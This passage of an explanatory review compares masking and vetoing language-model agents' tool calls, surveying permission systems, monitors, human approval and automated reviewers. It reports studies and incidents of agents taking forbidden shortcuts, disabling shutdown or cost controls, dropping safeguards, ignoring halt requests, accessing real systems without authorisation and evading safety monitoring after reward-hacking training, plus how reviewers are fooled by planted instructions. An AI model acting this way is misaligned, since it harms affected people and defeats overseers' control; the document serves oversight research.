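A language-model agent acts through *tools*, which are programs such as a calendar, a web browser or a database. The software around the model gives it a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies details such as a date. The software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

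Leaving a tool off the list is masking. A veto occurs when the model writes a call and a permission prompt, an access rule or a classifier that recognises unsafe calls stops it from running. Suppose an office assistant has to find room for a meeting in a full calendar, and its designers don't want it to delete existing events. They can withhold the tool for deleting events or refuse every call that would delete an event.

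Masking an action in a policy network sets its probability to zero, but a language model can still write a call to a tool that isn't on its tool list, perhaps because it saw the tool in its training text. The software then returns an error, which the model reads much as it would a refusal. To prevent the attempt, the developer would have to apply a mask as the model generates text.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a permission system that uses both methods. Before an agent sees a web page in a browser, the system hides the parts that the agent has no permission to use. When the agent calls an application directly, the system intercepts the call, works out which permissions it needs, and returns an error if the user hasn't granted them.

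Those permissions can depend on the details of the call. An agent with permission to read January's events may call the calendar tool for January but not for February. A tool list can't express this rule unless the designer builds a separate tool for each month. Masks for language-model agents therefore tend to be coarse, while a veto can depend on everything the agent wrote.

### Refusals that the agent can read

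A Q-learner changes its behaviour after a veto only as its value estimates change, but a language model can read the error message and try something else on the next step without any change to its weights. Refusing a language model's call and letting it try again is therefore no longer equivalent to masking.

The refusal message can also give the agent information that a mask would not. If the assistant reads that deleting events needs the owner's approval, it learns that a delete tool exists and that somebody objects to its use. It might then ask the owner, or it might move the event to next year, which frees the slot just as well. Moving the event is a nearest unblocked strategy, found within a single conversation. An assistant without a delete tool could also move the event, but it wouldn't have been warned that somebody objects to deleting it.

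Some tools are general enough to do what other tools do. A command line, for example, lets an agent run almost any program by typing commands. If the assistant has a command line where its login details work, removing the delete tool achieves little, because the assistant could delete the same event with a command. The designer can withhold the command line too, but a programming agent can do little without it. If the agent keeps the command line, something has to check what each command does.

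*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) places this check at the level of system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Fixed rules settle the common cases. For the rest, a second language model assesses whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary a request looks, the higher the model's confidence must be that it is safe. A refused request fails with a permission error, but the rest of the tool's work can continue, and the agent receives a summary of the refused requests.

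In one test of AgentBouncer, a tool meant to check a code change also secretly deleted a system file. Neither the call nor its output looked suspicious. Defences that saw only the calls and outputs either missed the deletion or refused so many harmless calls that the agent couldn't finish. AgentBouncer refused only the deletion, and the agent completed its task.

AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.4% to 10.6%. When not under attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its programming tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% unsupervised. The attacks used planted instructions or malicious code, so the test doesn't show how well AgentBouncer would contain an agent that was itself trying to evade the check. About one attack in ten still worked, so it also doesn't provide the kind of guarantee a shield does.

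### When the official route is closed

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary technical work. Its benchmark, published in May, has seven tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut.

| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Validate an audit report | Reconcile the accounts and run the official check | Transfer funds into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes |
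| Keep a cloud service within budget | Scale services and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Submit from an account with higher privileges |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Pause if maintenance blocks it | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run from a cost-control shutdown | Export the work and request an extension | Disable the shutdown controls |
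| Finish analyses before a machine is retired | Submit through the official tool | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets across shifts | Use the official handover queue | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

The agents worked in simulated workspaces with files, logs and policy documents. The prompt stated the task but didn't mention the shortcut. A program detected shortcuts from the final state of the workspace, not from the agent's own account, and the researchers corrected two of its results by hand.

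Each task came in eight variants. Ten models attempted every variant of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. The counts below follow from the paper's totals and the differences it reports between variants.

| Variant | Shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | forbidden | open | 4 |
| Agent under observation | forbidden | open | 6 |
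| Vague policy | unclear | open | 14 |
| Critical stakes | forbidden | open | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | forbidden | open | 3 |
| Permission given | permitted | open | 17 |
| Permission given, shortcut useless | permitted | open | 1 |
| Official route blocked | forbidden | blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. They had permission in 18 of these, so the overall figure is not a rate of rule-breaking. In the five variants that clearly forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 54 of 1,050 runs, also 5.1%. But 37 of those 54 runs were in the variant with the blocked route, and the rate across the other four was 2%.

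Agents took forbidden shortcuts in 17.6% of runs when the official route was blocked and nothing else would complete the task, up from 1.9% when it was open. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

The blocked variant closes the legitimate route and leaves the forbidden one open, with only a written rule against it, so it neither masks nor vetoes the unsafe act. The result is still relevant to masks and vetoes because an over-cautious check can also close legitimate routes, as when barring the road sent the delivery robot across the football pitch.

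Most of the agents that took shortcuts had seen the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed that the agent took a shortcut in pursuit of the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits, although this doesn't prove that it understood them.

In the budget task, the permitted savings left a shortfall of 500 credits. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

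Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three tasks (the budget, the rollout and the retiring machine) accounted for 73 of the cases. Because the cases are so concentrated, the averages are a poor guide to how another model would behave on another task.

The researchers then reran the two Gemini models on those three tasks with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did stating the limit in the prompt or giving them an official way to report that they were stuck. The samples are small, but the last result supports Baum and colleagues' suggestion that developers let agents stop when the legitimate route fails.

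### When a safeguard fails

A tool call may also fail because of a fault rather than a refusal. The agent then faces a similar choice between stopping, finding another safe route and carrying on regardless. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested what agents do when the failed tool is a safeguard.

The experiment used twelve tasks of three types, in which the agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or check its access rights before querying a database. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs: with everything working, with faults injected at random, and with faults aimed at the safeguard.

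| Condition | Any action without its safeguard | Safeguard dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) |
| Faults aimed at the safeguard | 49.4% | 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) |

Agents skipped a safeguard in a third of the runs where everything worked, so faults explain only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had worked without one from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its safeguards in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. Random faults affected the safeguards less often than targeted ones, which explains part of the difference in results between the two.

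In 39 of the 50 runs where the agent dropped a safeguard after a fault, it still completed the task, so someone who checked only the finished work would not have noticed the missing safeguard.

A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, varied what the agents were told about the fault. The description of the safeguard made little overall difference. Agents dropped the safeguard in 43 of 143 runs when the message described it as failed, 44 of 143 when it was described as incomplete, and 48 of 142 when its state was described as unknown. In 68 runs, the agent went ahead even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

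In this experiment, agents dropped safeguards while replanning. Every unsafe action came in a new response that the agent wrote after reading about the failure, not from a call it had already queued.

Ma and colleagues then added a veto. Whichever tool the agent used, a gate checked every sensitive action just before it took effect and refused it unless the required protection was in place. Like the shield on the water tank, the gate had to keep track of what had already happened, because a copy preserves the original file only if it is made before the file is changed, and a scan stops counting once the document has changed.

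The researchers compared three arrangements over 864 runs with four models: no gate, a gate that returned only a general refusal, and a gate that also gave guidance on how to recover. All three offered the same tools. In half of the runs, the first three calls to the safeguard failed.

The agents took unprotected actions in 97 runs, all without a gate. Neither gate let one through in 576 runs, as expected of a correctly built gate. The two gates differed in how much work the agents finished. When the safeguard failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the plain refusal and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with the plain refusal and 35 of 35 with guidance. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task with the plain refusal, so guidance could help it only slightly.

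The improvement for GPT-4o mini is less certain because its confidence interval extends to zero, while the interval for DeepSeek Flash runs from 8 to 36 percentage points. For at least some models, then, the wording of a refusal affects whether the agent can still complete its task, even when the safety rule and the available tools stay the same.

### Asking an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a June test of whether a clear request is enough to make an agent withdraw. The test used a standard message that a server can send to ask an agent to withdraw. The message doesn't block anything, so it is weaker than a veto.

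In the first experiment, agents had working login details and had to check the free disk space on a server. When they connected, they saw a message that the server did not allow automated access. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all five trials, and the coding agent Claude Code withdrew in both of its trials. Without the message, the agents completed the task.

When told in the prompt that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, but the other two agents still withdrew. Munirathinam considers GPT-4o's response arguably correct, since an authorised operator may overrule a general notice.

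A larger experiment with five models gave less favourable results. Among the agents that received the message, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew 55% to 75% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B mostly failed to engage with the message. The agents did distinguish between messages, as none withdrew in 176 trials where the server only asked for caution or a slower pace.

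Stopping an agent that had already started was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to run a series of harmless checks on a server, and after the first or second command they were told to halt. They ignored the instruction in all 40 trials and ran an average of about 2.5 more commands.

Whether the agents noticed the instruction depended on where it appeared. They never mentioned it in 20 trials when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in a later test with the same set-up, so not all models share this failure.

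Munirathinam also tested a program that ended the run as soon as the halt instruction appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when stopping was left to the agents. The five models named above date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. But an operator has no reason to depend on an agent's cooperation when software can enforce the stop.

### What to do with a denied request

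Refused tool calls are a normal part of an agent's work, since a user rarely knows in advance every permission a task will need. Sharma and Grossman let the user choose among four ways of handling a refusal, and the choice becomes part of the agent's standing instructions.

| Mode | What happens after a refusal | Who grants the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission | User |
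| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the restricted resource, or asks how to proceed | Nobody, unless the user steps in |
| Infer | A language model works out the missing permission and proposes it | User |
| "YOLO" | A language model works out the permission and grants it, and the agent tries again | Language model |

*Ask* keeps the rule in force but makes the agent wait, and every request takes some of the user's time. *Infer* saves the user from writing the permission, but planted text could manipulate the language model into proposing a broader permission than the task needs, which a hurried user might approve.

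In the last mode, the system still refuses the first attempt but then grants whatever the agent needs to succeed, which removes the protection. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where a log is enough.

They count *Skip* among the safest modes because the agent never gains a permission that the user didn't grant. But a workaround can still produce the result that the rule was meant to prevent. The office assistant that moves an event to next year has skipped the delete tool as instructed, but it has still removed the appointment from its original date. *Skip* therefore suits rules that protect a particular resource, such as a private calendar, better than rules that are meant to serve a broader aim, such as keeping the owner's appointments.

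The other studies suggest two more responses. The system can state which condition is unmet and how to meet it, as Ma and colleagues' second gate did. It can also give the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck, which reduced the shortcuts the Gemini models took.

In the most serious cases, a developer can end the run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for an agent's attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so the agent cannot replan. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it after several incidents in its own and others' tests.

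### Incidents at Anthropic in 2026

In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The testers thus believed they had withheld internet access. When that mask failed, there was no backup. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such exercises, and the prompts didn't say which systems were off limits.

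Anthropic identified two recurring faults: the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems they had reached were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In one case, the model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the mask fails, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real. Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

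This matches the blocked variant of *Instrumental Choices*. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. In Anthropic's simulated tests, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

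Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access instead of withholding it. Claude Mythos 5 used that access beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) contains the closest parallel to an agent getting around a veto. It groups unintended actions into four categories, two of which involve restrictions. In one, Claude worked around a barrier to data that required payment or authorisation. In the other, it got past the limits of the tool it used to fetch web pages. The remaining two categories are exploiting a software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

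Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. They show that current models sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. The post describes examples rather than a controlled test, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. It withheld the whole tool after finding that limits on the tool's use had not been enough.

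### What refusals could teach during training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as they use tools, so they have to decide how a refused call affects the reward. Suppose the office assistant tries to delete an event, receives a refusal, moves the event to next year instead, and books the meeting. If the reward depends only on the booking, a policy-gradient update makes every step the assistant wrote more likely, including the refused call and the workaround.

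Subtracting a penalty for the refused call would discourage the attempt, but the assistant could then learn to move the event straight away. Ending the run without a reward is a harsher penalty, which could teach the assistant to respect the rule or to phrase its calls so that the classifier doesn't recognise them. To make stopping worthwhile, the developer would have to reward the assistant for asking the owner.

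Anthropic faced this problem when it moved its classifier from testing to training. It modified the training version so that models would have no incentive to evade it. In its account, the company doesn't explain how it did this or report any comparison of ways to score a blocked call.

The account does include an experiment on training that rewards success by illegitimate means. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which it was possible to cheat. In later simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before that training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Unlike ordinary work, the environments allowed cheating, but they did not score refusals differently. Still, the result suggests that an agent rewarded for workarounds in training may look for them elsewhere.

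These studies also do not directly compare withholding a tool with refusing its use. Ma and colleagues gave every group the same tools, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues left the shortcut available in every variant. Sharma and Grossman show in case studies that their system enforces permissions both ways, but they do not measure which leads to more workarounds.

Researchers could test the two methods directly by giving the same models the same task and general tools, then withholding the delete tool from one group and refusing every call to it in the other. They would count how often each group got rid of the event by other means. The existing results don't settle which group would do so more often. Reminding the Gemini models of the policy made them take fewer shortcuts, which suggests that an informative refusal could work better than withholding the tool without explanation. But in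 68 of Ma and colleagues' runs, the agents read that a protection was missing and carried on without it.

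## What each method shows an overseer and demands of one

In that experiment, the agents whose calls were refused would leave a log of every attempt to delete the event. The agents without a delete tool would leave few such traces, so nobody could tell how many would have used one. But vetoing requires a person or a program to judge every call in time to stop it.

### Reading a record of vetoes

A single vetoed proposal is weak evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve. A learner that explores at random will sometimes propose a barred action, and some learners keep proposing one even though it never works. For language-model agents, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four possible reasons for a dangerous action, any of which could explain a blocked deletion. The agent may be going further than the user wanted in an effort to help, misjudging what the action will affect,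 acting on planted text that has hijacked it, or pursuing a goal of its own.

Several attempts together reveal more than one alone. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. One such search could be routine, but a series of them suggests that the agent was looking for a way past the error. Refusals can also be used to build tests. Anthropic assembled 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, some from sessions in which an employee had refused the agent's request.

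A mask can also leave some evidence, because a network scores the barred actions before the mask overwrites those scores. The software can therefore log the probability those actions would have received. Lipkin and colleagues get the total probability of the permitted options, Z, as a by-product of masking. If Z is 0.1, the model would have picked a barred option nine times in ten without the mask.

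This evidence is poor for an agent that trained with the mask, because its scores for barred actions reflect only what it learned in other states. It is better for a language model that trained without the mask. There is no such evidence for a tool the developer left off the list, because the model has no description of the tool to respond to.

### Why a falling veto rate is ambiguous

Suppose the delivery robot proposes the playground on 400 of every 1,000 trips at first, but on only 10 of every 1,000 later. It may have learned to take the road, moved to the unchecked gate, or switched to the schoolyard. The veto log looks the same in all three cases, but two other counts would distinguish them.

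| What the robot now does | Trips through the checked gate | Trips that endanger children |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the road | unchanged | stay near zero |
| Uses the unchecked gate | fall | rise |
| Drives through the schoolyard | unchanged | rise |

The second count has to measure the danger directly, for example by how close the robot came to a child. A designer who counts only trips through places on the barred list will miss trips through the schoolyard, which is not on the list.

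Neither count shows what the robot would do if the check failed. To find out, an overseer can test the robot in simulated states with the check switched off. The overseer can also keep a fixed set of recorded states and regularly compute the probability the policy gives to barred actions in them, without executing any actions. Because the states are fixed, this probability can't fall merely because the robot has started visiting different states.

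Saunders and colleagues found that an agent can rarely attempt a forbidden action and still have an unstable policy. Their Pong agent, which a blocker kept away from the bottom of the screen, eventually tried to go there only about once in 100 games. But even in an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of making the forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing the network's weights cut the attempts to a quarter, and they stopped when the agent also always took its most probable action. The researchers concluded that continued training was making the agent forget that the move was bad.

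Users of coding agents face a similar uncertainty. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued with a different approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

### How many verdicts each method needs

A mask requires the overseer to check every action before the agent chooses, while a veto requires a check of only the chosen action, plus a safe substitute in case it is rejected. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation for a discrete mask grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the computation for a veto with a fail-safe controller stays the same. If the system instead rejects the action and asks the agent to choose again, it needs 1/Z checks on average, where Z is the probability that the agent chooses an allowed action.

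| Actions on the menu | Mask | Veto with fail-safe | Asking again, Z = 1/2 | Asking again, Z = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |

Asking the agent again after a veto takes more work than masking when the agent strongly favours barred actions and the menu is short. Removing each refused action from the menu solves this, because the number of checks then cannot exceed the number of actions.

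The number of possible actions grows quickly when an action has several parts, though a veto still tests only the one the agent proposes. A robot arm with six joints and ten settings for each has a million possible actions. If the settings are continuous, the actions can't all be listed, so a mask has to describe the permitted ones as a region of the action space.

Vetoes have another advantage for open-ended actions, such as commands written by a language model. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that a user can't specify every permission in advance, because new subgoals come up during the task. For instance, whether deleting a project's temporary files is safe depends on how that project works.

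Some verdicts can be reused, so not every step needs the fresh verdicts assumed in the table. When there are few enough states and actions, a program can compute every mask before training and then look them up. A developer who writes a tool list for a language-model agent judges each of 20 tools once, whether the agent makes 50 calls or 5,000, while a person who vetoes individual calls has to judge every call. The list saves this work only because it allows or forbids whole tools, without distinguishing between calls to the same tool.

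Many products combine the two approaches. Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed in April 2026, 16 let users limit in advance where the agent could act, and 15 asked users to approve individual actions.

### When the check is wrong

If the check wrongly permits a harmful action, neither method stops it, and a learner that earns reward from the action will repeat it. Vetoes also carry the risk that, when verdicts vary and the agent can try again, a blocked action may be approved on a later attempt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model classify ten ambiguous tools by what they did, ten times each. Five received different labels on different runs.

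Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions. If each of three harmful attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but repeated attempts can still raise the chance that one gets through. Anthropic's system stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

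When the check wrongly bars a harmless action, the mistake is easier to find with a veto than with a mask. A wrongful veto appears in the log, where someone can spot it and correct the rule, while a mask removes the action before the agent can request it and so leaves no record. Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and the agent usually needs one retry after each mistake.

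A reviewer that misses fewer overeager actions tends to block more harmless ones. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the filter flags, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

The system can also pass uncertain cases to a person. In Yan's simulation of a rule that banned a whole category of tools, the classifier let through 14% of the banned tools and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it sent uncertain cases to the user, 11% of the banned tools still passed without review, and it needlessly held up 7% of the others. With a veto, the person has to settle only the uncertain actions that the agent proposes, while a mask would also require decisions about actions the agent might never choose.

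If a designer knows roughly how valuable each action is, a margin can prevent one costly mistake, which is removing the best action. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping action a in state s only if

Q_H(s,a) ≥ max Q_H(s,a′) − 2β

where Q_H is the designer's estimate of an action's value, β is the largest possible error in any estimate, and the maximum is over all actions a′. The best action always survives, because its estimate is at most β too low and any rival's is at most β too high. The same reasoning shows that no surviving action is more than 4β worse than the best.

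Suppose the estimates are 10, 8.5 and 7.5, and each could be wrong by 1. The rule removes the third action and keeps the other two, although the second could be worth 7.5 and the first 11. The proof covers one choice at a time and assumes the agent acts optimally afterwards, so repeated small losses can add up to more than 4β.

### Human vetoes in early experiments

The method Abel and colleagues call action pruning starts as a veto. In their example, a person watches an agent cross a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to enter the lava, the program leaves it where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or less. The agent receives no sign that a person intervened.

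When the person blocks an action, the program stores the state and action so that it can block the same move by itself next time. The person has to watch every step until the agent has tried every catastrophic move, and can then stop watching. A mask would require a verdict on every move in advance, whereas here the agent's attempts show the person which moves need blocking.

The researchers tested the method with a program in place of the human. In a simple ball-catching game with a speed limit, an unprotected agent eventually played almost as well as the protected one, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse.

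A table of blocked moves is impractical when an agent sees a different image at almost every step. Saunders and colleagues therefore replaced the table with a neural network that imitates human vetoes. They tested it on three Atari games. The games ran slowly for about four hours while a person watched, then at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours with the network in the person's place.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with human and network blocking |
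|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | never happened |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | never happened |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on level 1 | about once in 10,000 frames, compared with once in 200 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 forbidden outcomes in each game. Agents that received large penalties but no vetoes caused far fewer, though their rate never settled at zero. The Road Runner figure comes from the corrected network, after the agent got past an earlier version.

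The researchers chose outcomes that a person could prevent at the last moment, but many accidents can't be prevented that late. In Pong, for example, a player may lose a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to understand the game well to veto that mistake.

They also estimated how much human time the method requires:

time = seconds per frame × frames per forbidden attempt × forbidden attempts needed for training

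In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden move took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. It was this quick because the untrained agent attempted the move about once every 166 frames. After the agent had learned to avoid the move, it tried only once in about 100,000 frames. At that rate from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

Harder games could take even longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out forbidden actions early, or calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation.

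### People approving an agent's actions

Coding agents now routinely ask people to approve or veto their actions. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure was 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but this is still a poor result for human review.

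They also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A veto rate could therefore also fall because the reviewer is tired, since refusals of dangerous commands could drop by about 70% without any change in the agent. An overseer could check for this as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request.

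Frequent prompts also lead people to give up their veto. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't include an explanation of what the command would do. Because the sample includes only cases of damage, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

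Better prompts help but take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that can look harmless when a reviewer sees only the next step. In their example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

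Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

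The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had only 12 decisions to make. Unsafe requests are probably much rarer in ordinary work, where reviewers have less reason to expect one.

Setting rules in advance may not avoid the problem. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. A second decided only the cases that an automated reviewer referred to it. A third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The first group blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, the second 54% and the third 40%.

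The third group did worst because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, since they saw fewer prompts than the first group, which approved only 40%. Yan added some participants to the third group without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. The few "never" rules stopped every unrequested action they covered.

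### Handing the veto to software

Developers increasingly let another model make the first decision on whether to allow an agent's action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it.

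In an example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven refused cases and asked the user in the other three. A person would have needed more than six hours to judge all 720 requests at 33 seconds each, the median time for Hossain and colleagues' best display.

The reviewer approved 99% of requests, an even higher share than human users do. In tests with artificial examples, however, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. An overseer can therefore learn little from the approval rate about how carefully a reviewer checks requests, and has to measure that with requests whose correct answer is already known.

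Anthropic's reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, which could contain planted instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted a vague instruction as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

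Automated vetoes still leave a log, but it covers only what reaches the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox without making a request. Their testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.
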